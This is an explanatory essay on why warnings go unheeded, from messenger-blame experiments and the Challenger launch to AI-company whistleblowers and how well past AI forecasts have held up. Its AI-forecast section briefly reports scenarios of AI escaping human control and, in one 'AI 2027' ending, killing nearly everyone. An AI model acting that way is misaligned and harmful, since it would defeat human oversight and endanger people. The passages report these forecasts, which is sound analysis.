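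An earlier experiment shows that people sometimes soften bad news by questioning the evidence behind it. Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, asked women to mark a test taken by a friend or a stranger and then deliver the score, which the experimenter had secretly fixed. The women waited longer before delivering a low score, and only those with a low score to deliver questioned whether the test was any good. An engineer who tells the boss "of course, the data are limited" may be doing the same thing. But the data may really be limited, and the boss can't easily tell whether they are.

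### Blaming the messenger for a lottery

People who bring bad news have some reason to expect a bad reception. John, Blunden and Liu (2019), in *Shooting the Messenger*, ran eleven experiments on how people regard someone who brings bad news but did nothing to cause it. In the first, participants could win $2 if a research assistant drew the right kind of number from a hat. The assistant handed the number to a colleague, who read it out. Participants who lost rated this colleague less likeable than winners did.

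In another experiment, participants imagined hearing the result of a skin biopsy from one nurse while a second nurse was there to book the next appointment. Warren (2019) explains in *“Shooting the messenger” is a psychological reality* that bad news lowered the rating of the nurse who delivered it but not that of the other nurse. Participants disliked the messenger more when the news was surprising. Those who imagined a three-hour flight delay especially disliked the airline employee who announced it if another plane had been given their departure slot.

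John and colleagues think people dislike the messenger partly because, in trying to make sense of bad luck, they look for somebody who intended it. In one experiment, participants guessed whether the main headline in the next day's *Wall Street Journal* would have an odd or even number of words. Those who guessed wrong tended to believe that the researcher who told them so had been hoping they would lose. Participants disliked the messenger less when they knew the messenger wanted them to win, for instance because the messenger would also get money. According to Everyday Psych, apologizing or expressing sympathy was not enough.

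These effects come from experiments with small sums, imagined events and ratings of strangers, and a low rating is much less serious than losing a job. But an employee with a warning may be in a worse position than the assistant with the hat. The assistant had no stake in the draw, whereas an employee who reports that a project is failing may have opposed it or may want a bigger budget, so a boss who suspects a motive will sometimes be right. One of the experiments also found that people judged messengers with bad news to be less competent, which matters more for a warning than likeability does.

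### Why employees keep quiet

Reporting bad news to a superior carries an extra difficulty, because the superior controls the messenger's pay and prospects. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) cites several studies in which subordinates played down bad news when reporting to a superior. Those who wanted promotion and did not trust their boss seem to have done this most, though the evidence is inconsistent.

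*Sounds of Silence* summarises Morrison and Milliken's theory of why whole organisations go quiet, which they call organisational silence. They trace it to senior managers who fear criticism, particularly from below, and who assume, without ever saying so, that employees are out for themselves, that those at the top know best, and that agreement is a sign of health. These managers therefore ask for few opinions and respond to criticism with irritation. Employees talk to each other and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless, and the managers mistake this silence for consensus. Morrison and Milliken expect the problem to be worse in organisations with many layers of management, because people at the top rarely meet people at the bottom and have less reason to trust them.

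Employees can also overestimate the danger of speaking up, and may be afraid to do so even under a manager who has never punished anyone for it. If someone criticises a plan in March and misses a promotion in June, colleagues may conclude that the criticism was the reason. They may be wrong, but they can only find out by criticising something themselves, and few will take that risk.

To find out what employees were afraid of, Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 full-time workers who were studying part-time for a business degree. Thirty-four had at some point felt unable to tell a boss about an issue they thought was important. Over a third had kept quiet about the poor performance of a colleague or boss, and a similar share about problems with how the organisation worked.

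| Reason for silence | Share of the 40 who gave it |
|---|---|
| Being labelled a troublemaker or complainer | 30% |
| Damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| It would make no difference | 25% |
| Retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion | 22.5% |
| Harming or embarrassing someone else | 20% |

Outright punishment ranked fourth among the interviewees' fears about speaking up. Most of the fears were about colleagues, and one interviewee wondered about becoming "an outcast in the family". A boss who promises not to fire anyone for speaking up deals with only a small part of the problem. Of the 34 who had felt unable to speak, 26 said others knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it, so each may have been waiting for somebody else to go first.

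The figure of 34 out of 40 is less alarming than it sounds, because a single occasion of silence in a whole job was enough to count, and about half of those interviewed said they were generally comfortable raising concerns. The interviewers also had no way to check whether the unspoken concerns were correct, so some of that silence may have spared managers groundless complaints.

In a later laboratory experiment and two surveys, Morrison, See and Pan found that people who felt they had little power were more likely to withhold concerns, according to NYU Stern. Because people who feel powerful also tend to take less advice, employees who do speak up may find that the bosses who most need to listen are the least inclined to.

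In *Can we talk?*, Scrimpshire, Lensges and colleagues (2021) surveyed employees of a large healthcare organisation over three weeks. They counted it as withholding if an employee reported an event but blurred the worst details. Employees with a good relationship with their manager felt more empowered and withheld less, especially if they were not preoccupied with the bottom line. The cause could also run the other way, because employees may earn their manager's trust by reporting problems openly. An older survey of more than 300 public utility employees, described by The Decision Lab, also found that those who trusted their supervisor distorted information less. Employees who were unsure what their job required, as Glen Lester's reluctant messengers may have been, distorted it more.

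### A boiler and four managers

When managers at each level soften a warning, the person at the top can end up hearing of a much smaller risk. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 40% chance that a factory boiler will burst this winter. The warning passes through four managers, and each describes the risk as half what they were told, so the chief executive hears that the chance is 2.5%.

| Who is speaking | What they say | Chance the listener infers |
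|---|---|---|
| Inspector | "It could easily burst this winter." | 40% |
| Foreman | "There's a real risk with the boiler." | 20% |
| Plant manager | "The boiler needs attention soon." | 10% |
| Regional director | "We have some concerns about a boiler." | 5% |
| Vice-president | "Maintenance is keeping an eye on it." | 2.5% |

Replacing the boiler costs $2 million and an explosion would cost $20 million, so by the cost-loss rule the chief executive should replace it if the chance of an explosion is above 10%. At 2.5%, waiting looks sensible. Nobody has lied, and each manager could defend their own wording, but the expected loss appears to be $500,000 when it is really $8 million.

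A chief executive who knew that each of the four managers halved the risk could multiply every reported risk by 16. But if the next vice-president reported honestly that another boiler had a 2.5% chance of bursting, the chief executive would read that as 40% and replace that boiler too. Softening therefore makes it hard for the chief executive to tell grave warnings from mild ones. Managers may also fail to pass warnings on. If each of the four passes on four warnings in five, only 41% reach the chief executive.

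### The Challenger launch decision

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two booster rockets that rubber O-rings should have sealed. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had been worried about these seals for a year. In July 1985 he wrote to Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, that a failure could be "a catastrophe of the highest order".

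The forecast for the launch was below freezing, and cold rubber is slow to spring back and fill a gap. According to the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, Thiokol's engineers recommended on a conference call with NASA the evening before that it not launch if the O-rings were colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, challenged their reasoning and asked whether they expected him to wait until April. Another Marshall official said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it.

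Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued again for delay. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers agreed to recommend the launch without asking the engineers to vote. The commission concluded that the managers had reversed the recommendation to accommodate a major customer.

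Boisjoly and Thompson had plainly stated the danger to people who could stop the launch, so the MUM effect can't explain why it went ahead. But their evidence had a weakness, because one of the warmest flights had also come back with soot behind its seals and Boisjoly admitted that he couldn't quantify the effect of cold. The discussion focused on flights with damaged seals. When the commission added the undamaged ones, the link between cold and damage was much clearer. All four flights with joints below 65°F had shown damage, compared with three of the 20 or so warmer ones. A chart that included every flight might have helped the engineers more than a higher rank would have.

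What happened next looks more like the boiler example. At NASA's request, Thiokol put its new recommendation in writing, and it described the temperature data as inconclusive. Late that night Mulloy and Stanley Reinartz, his superior at Marshall, telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme. They told him the ships sent to recover the boosters were in heavy seas, but they did not mention the O-rings. At about five in the morning Reinartz told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that it had been settled. Jesse Moore, the NASA official who gave the final approval, heard nothing about the concern.

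Mulloy and Reinartz told the commission that the question belonged at their level and that they had resolved it there. Most organisations need some rule that problems resolved at one level go no higher, or the person at the top would hear about every minor fault. But when a manager applies that rule to a warning he has just rejected, nobody else reviews his decision.

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) argues that the managers were not knowingly gambling with lives. Over several years they had come to accept damaged O-rings as normal, because every shuttle with damaged seals had returned safely. If so, Mulloy left the O-rings out of his call because he thought the matter was closed, not because he was afraid of Aldrich. The twenty-four successful flights had reassured him much as earlier doses reassured the patient who went on to take 1,000 mg, but the colder morning,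 like the larger dose, was a new test.

The Decision Lab offers another example of softening at NASA. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that engineers put the chance of a shuttle engine failure at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 300, while NASA's management put it at 1 in 100,000. Four levels would each have had to divide the risk by more than four to turn the first figure into the second. But nobody traced the estimate up the hierarchy, and the managers may have worked out their own figure separately. The estimates also described the main engines, not the booster joints.

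Boisjoly gave the commission his memos and testified about the conference call. By his own account, Thiokol then kept him away from NASA and colleagues shunned him, some because they feared for their jobs if the company lost its contract. He went on sick leave that summer with depression and headaches and never returned. A federal court dismissed his lawsuits against Thiokol in 1988, the same year the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him a prize for his conduct.

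Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior man at the launch site, had refused to sign the recommendation to launch and also told the commission about the engineers' objections. Thiokol moved him to a lesser job. After the commission's chairman protested and members of Congress threatened the company's contracts, Thiokol put him in charge of redesigning the booster joint. His warning was no more accurate than Boisjoly's, and his career recovered in large part because outsiders with power over Thiokol intervened. Without the explosion there would have been no inquiry, and people at Thiokol might have remembered both men as the engineers who nearly lost the company its best customer by objecting to a launch in cold weather.

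### Staff who warn inside AI companies

Boisjoly could at least describe the conference call in public. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the share of the company they had already earned, which was often worth more than all their other savings. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign. He told *The New York Times* that refusing put about $1.7 million at risk.

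Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, bearing his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within days the company told former employees that it would not enforce the terms, and released most of them from their promise not to criticise it. That July, Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses. It said it would stop using them routinely and would not enforce them against anyone raising a safety concern.

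Terms like these reduce what outsiders can learn from silence. As an invented example, suppose an AI company is equally likely to be careless or careful. If departing employees were free to speak, 40% of those leaving a careless company would publicly criticise its safety, compared with 5% of those leaving a careful one. When ten people leave and none complains, an outsider should be 99% sure that the company is careful. If a contract stops nine in ten complaints, the outsider should be only 59% sure. OpenAI's agreement was secret, so outsiders had no reason to adjust for it.

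It is harder to establish whether any AI company has dismissed people for raising safety concerns. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024. He said the company had earlier given him a formal warning for sending the board a memo about weak security, and that it cited the memo when it fired him. The official reason was that he had leaked information by sharing a planning document, which he considered harmless, with outside researchers. OpenAI told *The New York Times* that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

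In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a policy executive who had opposed its plans to allow erotic content in ChatGPT. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the company told her she was dismissed for discriminating against a male colleague, which she said was false. OpenAI denied that her departure was related to the issues she had raised. In both cases outsiders can't check the employer's stated reason, and the employee had a grievance. An employee who criticises the company can also break its rules, so the timing alone does not settle either case. The timing may still worry the colleagues who remain, as Morrison and Milliken would predict.

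More of the known critics resigned. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling very advanced AI, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power for its research. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Jacob Coxon also gave a public warning when resigning from Anthropic in September 2026. They spoke publicly, but a researcher who resigns loses access to the systems and a place in the meetings where managers decide what to release.

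In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to drop non-disparagement terms that covered risks, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board and outside experts, and not to retaliate against staff who went public after other channels failed. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate was important. It already had an anonymous hotline. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

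## When do people reject a warning because of the warner's group?

People are most likely to reject a warning because of the warner's group when the danger has become a party issue and taking it seriously looks like siding with opponents. In experiments, the same argument persuades people more or less depending on who seems to be making it. Researchers disagree about whether listeners are protecting their place in a group or honestly trust different sources. But good arguments still persuade people whose own party leaders take the opposite view.

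### How a danger becomes a party issue

Boisjoly and the managers who overruled him worked for the same company, but many public warnings come from people whom listeners regard as political opponents. In *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (2007), Kahan, Braman and colleagues proposed that people judge claims about danger in a way that protects their standing in a group they value, a tendency they called identity-protective cognition.

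The process starts when people associate belief in a danger with one side. Suppose a woman in a town full of gun owners hears that keeping a gun at home endangers her children. If she accepts this, she must believe that something her family and friends value is harmful, and they may think less of her for saying so. She can avoid the conflict by deciding that the research is weak or that the researcher isn't much of an expert, and she may do this without noticing. On an issue such as climate change, a mistaken opinion does her almost no harm, because one person's opinion doesn't alter the climate, but disagreeing with her friends hurts her immediately.

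Most dangers never become party issues. Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, compare two American vaccines against sexually transmitted viruses that can cause cancer. The hepatitis B vaccine went through the usual administrative approval without a party fight. The vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), the main cause of cervical cancer, ended up in state legislatures because of decisions by its manufacturer, Merck. Politicians argued over whether to make it compulsory for schoolgirls, which women's groups lobbied for and religious groups lobbied against. Many parents could therefore learn which side their group was on before they learned much about the vaccine. However, the comparison covers only two vaccines, and American politics had changed in the years between them.

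In September 2017, as Florida ordered about 6.5 million residents to evacuate for Hurricane Irma, the conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh cast doubt on the official forecasts. Long, Chen and Rohla (2020) found in *Political Storms* that 34% of likely Trump voters evacuated, compared with 45% of likely Clinton voters. Earlier hurricanes had produced no such gap. The gap remained when the researchers compared people living within 150 metres of each other. These neighbours had presumably heard many of the same false alarms, so the cry-wolf effect can't easily explain the difference. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the gap was widest on the two days after Limbaugh's broadcast, though by the second day he had hinted to listeners that he would evacuate too.

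These Floridians were risking their lives, so people evidently follow their group even when a mistake could be deadly. Some may simply have believed Limbaugh. Politics was only part of the reason people stayed, because 55% of likely Clinton voters didn't evacuate either.

### An expert with the wrong opinion

A 2007 paper by Kahan and colleagues tried to explain why white American men worry less than women and minorities about dangers ranging from pollution to handguns. *Gender, race, and perceived risk* had earlier traced most of the difference to about 30% of white men, who judged the risks to be extremely low. Kahan and colleagues surveyed 1,800 people and scored their values on two scales. The first measured whether people thought characteristics such as sex and class should help determine people's roles (hierarchists) or not (egalitarians). The second measured whether they wanted people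 to look after themselves (individualists) or society to provide for them (communitarians). Race and sex affected people's fears only in combination with these values. The unusually fearless white men were hierarchical individualists, and the warnings often criticised activities that were part of the roles they valued.

A survey can show that values and fears are correlated, but not that one causes the other. In *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) therefore ran an experiment with 1,538 adults. One argument was that HPV infects nearly half of sexually active Americans and that the vaccine is safe. The other was that the vaccine could have unknown side effects and that vaccinated girls would have more unprotected sex. Some participants read neither argument, some read both without attribution, and the rest read both under photographs of two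 invented professors, whose book titles hinted at their values. One had supposedly written *The War on American Manhood*, and another *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia*.

The table shows estimated concern about the vaccine, on a scale from 1 to 4, for people with moderately strong values of each kind.

| What participants read | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
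|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Both arguments, no names | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Each argument from the kind of professor they would expect | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| The same professors with their arguments swapped | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |

When the professors swapped arguments, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared. But the professors' identities weren't the only influence. Egalitarian communitarians were inclined to favour the vaccine, yet those who read the unsigned arguments were more worried about it than those who read nothing. People's values and their closeness to the professors together explained only 7% of the variation in answers. The researchers tested the named professors four months after the other conditions, so comparisons between the top two rows and the bottom two are less exact.

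In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman tested whether good credentials would keep people from dismissing a warner. They described a scientist to about 1,500 adults and asked whether he was a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert. He had a doctorate from a leading university and belonged to the National Academy of Sciences. Only the passage from his book varied. Hierarchical individualists were over 70 percentage points less likely than egalitarian communitarians to call him an expert when he wrote that climate change was an established danger, and over 50 points more likely when he wrote that the evidence was unsettled. Many people evidently judged the scientist's expertise by his conclusion, though the gaps were smaller when the subject was nuclear waste.

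### Allies who were bad at sorting shapes

A warner's politics can also affect how people judge them on subjects that have nothing to do with politics. This may have happened when Churchill, who opposed Indian self-government, gave MPs figures for German aircraft. In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) asked Americans to sort coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps". The categories were random, so nobody could work them out. Participants also answered political questions, and saw answers to both tasks from four partners who were presented as people but were really computer programs. Two partners agreed with the participant on 80% of the political questions, and two on 20%. In each pair, one partner sorted 80% of the shapes correctly and the other 50%, no better than guessing.

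Participants, who could earn a bonus for accuracy, then chose whose answers to see for new shapes. They most often chose the ally who was good at shapes. But in the first experiment, they chose the guessing ally more often than the accurate opponent (30% against 24%) and wrongly rated the guessing ally as more competent. When the researchers repeated the experiment, participants made the same mistake about competence, but the difference in their choices (27% against 23%) was small enough to be chance.

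In the first experiment, participants who saw an answer that contradicted their own changed their minds about as often when it came from the accurate opponent (58%) as when it came from the guessing ally (57%). The opponent's main difficulty was getting participants to look at their answers at all. The design may also have exaggerated the influence of politics, because participants had to show that they knew which partners shared their views to reach the second stage, but didn't have to show that they knew who was good at the shape task. More than a third failed the test about shared views.

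How people classify shapes as blaps doesn't affect their standing in a party, so identity-protective cognition doesn't easily explain the result. Marks and colleagues attribute it to the halo effect, in which a good or bad opinion of someone in one respect influences opinions of that person in other respects.

### Honest listeners who trust different people

The main objection to identity-protective cognition is that people who care only about the truth could behave the same way. The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath raised this objection in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019). Few people can check climate science for themselves, so most have to decide whom to believe. A woman whose church and local newspaper have been right about things she could check may reasonably trust them on things she can't. If they doubt climate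 scientists, she will too. An experimenter who knows only her politics and her answers can't tell whether she is protecting her standing in the group or relying on the sources she finds most credible.

An example with invented numbers shows how honest listeners could produce the result of the 2011 study without caring what any group thinks. Suppose a man is 90% sure that climate change is no great danger. He meets a scientist who is equally likely to be a good judge, right 90% of the time, or a poor one, right half the time. The man should put the chance that the scientist is a good judge at 62% if the scientist says there is little danger, but at 26% if the scientist warns of danger, because a good judge would rarely say something the man thinks is so likely to be false. For a neighbour who is 90% sure of the danger, the two percentages should be swapped.

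The vaccine experiment also can't show whether listeners are being loyal to a group or simply find people who share their values more reliable. A professor who shares their values should be more persuasive in both cases. To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to change people's motives without changing their information. Paying people for accurate answers, or making them feel more secure in their group, should change the answers of those who are protecting an identity, but not of those who are already trying to be right.

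Michael Thaler's *The Fake News Effect* (2024) used messages that gave people no reason to trust or distrust their source. Americans answered factual questions with political implications, such as how crime had changed under a president, by giving a figure they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true figure was higher, or lower, than their guess, either from a source that always told the truth or from one that always lied. Since they had considered both directions equally likely, the message gave them no evidence about which source had sent it. Yet they tended to think it came from the truthful source when it suited their party. Different levels of trust can't explain that, so at least some of the bias seems to come from what people want to believe.

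Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024), in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, varied the motives of 4,000 American adults. Some participants divided $20 between charities fighting climate change, while others could keep the money. If people deny climate change to excuse their own selfishness, those who could keep the money should have become more sceptical, but the researchers found no sign of this. This is evidence against one kind of motivated reasoning, but we can learn little from it about group loyalty, because participants' friends weren't watching them.

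Druckman still accepts the idea of motivated reasoning. Bayes, Druckman and Molden (2026), in *Motivated Reasoning and Political Polarization in Opinions about Extreme Weather*, conclude that it helps to create and sustain the party divide over climate change. They cite an experiment in which Republicans rated an argument about oil drilling as weaker when it came from Democrats, and Democrats showed a similar bias. But people who can't check the facts in an argument could reasonably rate it as weaker when it comes from a party they trust less. Reactions to a hurricane in North Carolina are harder to explain as honest judgements about whom to trust. Republicans directly affected by the hurricane moved closer to Democrats' views on average, but the most engaged and partisan Republicans became more sceptical of climate change.

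### Skilled readers and party leaders

If identity-protective cognition is strong, people who are good with numbers might use their skill to explain away unwelcome evidence. Kahan, Peters and colleagues tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), using a problem that is easy to get wrong. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse. Among patients who didn't use it, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of the cream's users improved, compared with 84% of the others, but the cream looks effective because 223 is the largest number.

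Other participants saw the same figures presented as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. People with poor numeracy were 25 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics, and highly numerate people were 45 points more likely. This result became famous because it suggested that teaching people to understand evidence could deepen their disagreements.

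Later researchers confirmed only part of this finding. Connor and colleagues (2020) used a similar problem about immigration with 746 people in western Europe. They again found that politics affected people's answers, but did not find that highly numerate people were more polarised. A preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues (2021) also failed to show that the most numerate were the most biased. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, nationally representative American sample. A warner therefore has little reason to fear that the listeners who understand the evidence best will resist it most.

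Opposition from party leaders doesn't seem to stop arguments from persuading people either. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested 48 messages on 24 policy issues with 4,531 supporters of the two main American parties. Some participants learned that their party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, disagreed with the message. This changed their opinions, often by more than the message did, but the message still persuaded them about as much as it persuaded people who hadn't heard the leader's position.

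Suppose a leader's opposition cuts support for a flood barrier from 50% to 40%, and a good argument for the barrier adds four points. On this evidence, support among people who hear both will be about 44%. The argument is still worth making, even though the leader's opposition has a larger effect. This pattern is more consistent with people weighing several sources than with people rejecting whatever threatens their group.

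The participants had agreed to read the messages, but in ordinary life people can avoid them. *Group Identity and Belief Formation* reports online experiments around the 2020 presidential election in which Americans avoided information from the other side. They also gave new information too little weight when they received it. Making the sources less conspicuous halved the avoidance. Like the accurate opponent in the shape-sorting game, a warner from the opposing party may go unheeded more because people never listen than because they listen and disagree.

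### Republicans who speak about climate change

Experiments on climate change suggest that a warner from the listener's own side is more persuasive, though the gains are modest. Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, gave Americans corrections about the scientific consensus from different political sources. Corrections from Republicans, who were speaking against their party's interest, were the most likely to persuade people to accept the consensus. The size of the effect varied with the listener's party.

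In *Shifting Republican views on climate change through targeted advertising* (2021), Goldberg and colleagues tried the same approach outside a laboratory. For a month, they showed online videos to Republicans in two competitive congressional districts. The speakers were people whom conservatives might trust, including a retired Air Force general and Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman. The campaign raised the share of Republicans who understood that climate change is happening, that humans cause it and that it does harm, but only by several percentage points.

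Neither experiment shows that the gains lasted. Benegal and Scruggs measured people's immediate reactions, and the month-long advertising experiment can't show what happens a year after the ads stop. For the gains to last, people would have to keep their new beliefs while talking with friends and listening to familiar commentators, most of whom had not changed their minds.

Knowing that scientists agree doesn't always persuade people. Bayes and colleagues cite a finding that 72% of strong Republicans recognised that scientists thought humans were causing climate change, but only 36% thought so themselves. A Republican speaker may help persuade the Republicans who know what scientists believe but don't trust them.

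Such speakers can be hard to find because their own side may punish them. According to Bayes and colleagues, Republican voters think less of officials who link natural disasters to climate change and consider them less competent to handle the next disaster. Inglis lost his party's primary by a wide margin in 2010 after proposing a carbon tax, though he had also angered voters by supporting the bank bailout. A politician who breaks with the party may therefore lose the standing that made the warning persuasive.

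Listeners may also suspect that someone has paid the speaker. In 2007 Rick Perry, the conservative Republican governor of Texas, ordered the country's first compulsory HPV vaccination programme for schoolgirls, and observers thought other conservatives might soften their opposition. The public then learned that Merck had contributed to his re-election campaign. The Texas legislature overturned the order, and Perry dropped his threat to veto its decision.

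## Have earlier warnings about AI been wrong?

Few of the best-known warnings about AI have clearly proved wrong, partly because few were specific enough to test. Several gave no date or probability, and others can't be checked until 2027 or later. The clearest failures are forecasts whose dates were too early. Warnings that AI would become good at hacking have been the most accurate.

### GPT-2 and fake news

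In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any piece of text, and declined to release the full version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it was worried about misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam, though people sometimes recall the episode as a false alarm about the end of the world. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

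OpenAI first released a version of GPT-2 that was 8% of the full size, according to MIT Technology Review, then released larger ones in stages. It published the full model in November 2019, and its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. Holding back the largest version probably achieved little. Readers gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 they gave the next largest, which was already public.

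The warning was premature for GPT-2 but more accurate about where the technology was heading. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* predicted that the problems would grow with later models, and machine-written spam and fake articles are now common.

The critics had a mixed record too. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) summarised language researchers' complaints that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get media attention. The first complaint looks weak now that GPT-2's successors run ChatGPT. Later events can't show whether the second was right, because it is about OpenAI's motive.

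### The statements of 2023 and the computing limits

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures, called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It asked whether society should let machines spread propaganda, take over all the jobs or escape human control, but did not say when any of this might happen. The institute assumed that AI as capable as people was possible and would come sooner than many expected, but its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) acknowledged, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this." The companies did not pause, and the more powerful models that followed caused no catastrophe.

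Two months later, hundreds of experts signed a sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) made clear that the sentence was about advanced future systems, so the harmlessness of 2023 models is hardly evidence against it.

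By the cost-loss rule, even a small chance of a great enough disaster can justify an expensive regulation. An appeal for AI regulation therefore doesn't imply that disaster would follow if nobody acted, though critics often read it that way. A decade without a disaster would not show that the appeal was wrong, just as a house that never burns down does not show that its owner was foolish to insure it.

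A policy proposal can contain a claim about where danger begins. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict rules for models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have had to pause or withdraw any model they could not prove trustworthy. Meta had already released Llama 2, a model above the lower limit, for free without any disaster. One protest group reportedly went further, saying that every model above 10^23 operations risked causing extinction.

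As an invented example, suppose that developers trained 200 models above such a limit, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of no catastrophe would be only 13%, so a safe record is evidence against a risk that high. Supporters of low limits can answer that a limit only determines which models should be checked. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mocked critics for treating a proposal to post a boy beside the sheep as a cry of "wolf". This argument is a good defence of a duty to test models, but a weaker defence of a duty to withdraw them. The lowest limits were misjudgements about where danger starts, but they were not failed forecasts.

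### "AI 2027" and other dated forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, published the scenario *AI 2027* with several colleagues in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding at the leading company early in 2027 and becomes far more capable than any human by the end of the year. In one of its two endings, AI then kills nearly everyone.

Kokotajlo already had a good record. In 2021 he wrote a forecast of the next five years, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* called a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of what then happened. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027*, so he was not a neutral judge.

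The dates have since moved in both directions. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported in January 2026 that the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and to reach superintelligence around 2034. Kokotajlo replied that the group already expected dates later than 2027 when it published. That answers the charge that the group had changed its story, but readers could reasonably have taken the title *AI 2027* as a forecast.

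By April the forecasts were moving earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's middle estimate for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November the research organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then all forecast that an AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. Forecasters should revise their estimates when the evidence changes, but estimates that move by several years within a single year are very uncertain, and planners should not rely heavily on any one of them.

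The early predictions of the AI 2027 scenario can already be checked. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. The best score on a standard coding test reached 74.5% by mid-2025, below the 85% they had expected, while OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, above the $18 billion they had expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that China had not merged its AI projects by the time the scenario predicted, and that a survey showed less public concern about AI than they had predicted.

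These authors graded their own forecast, but an outsider reached a similar result. *AI 2027 tracker* listed 53 predictions in April 2026 and judged 27 of them confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Four were behind, and the other 22 were too early to judge firmly. This is a good record for a detailed forecast, but it is much weaker evidence for the forecast's ending, because a forecaster can be right about revenue and coding tests and still be wrong about whether AI would turn on people.

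In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had fired that April, expected human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight of the essay's main predictions. It found three on track, four open or too early to grade, and one clearly wrong, the prediction that freely available models would fade away.

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) points out that this had not happened by September. AI does now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, so the forecast was premature.

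### Elections and jobs

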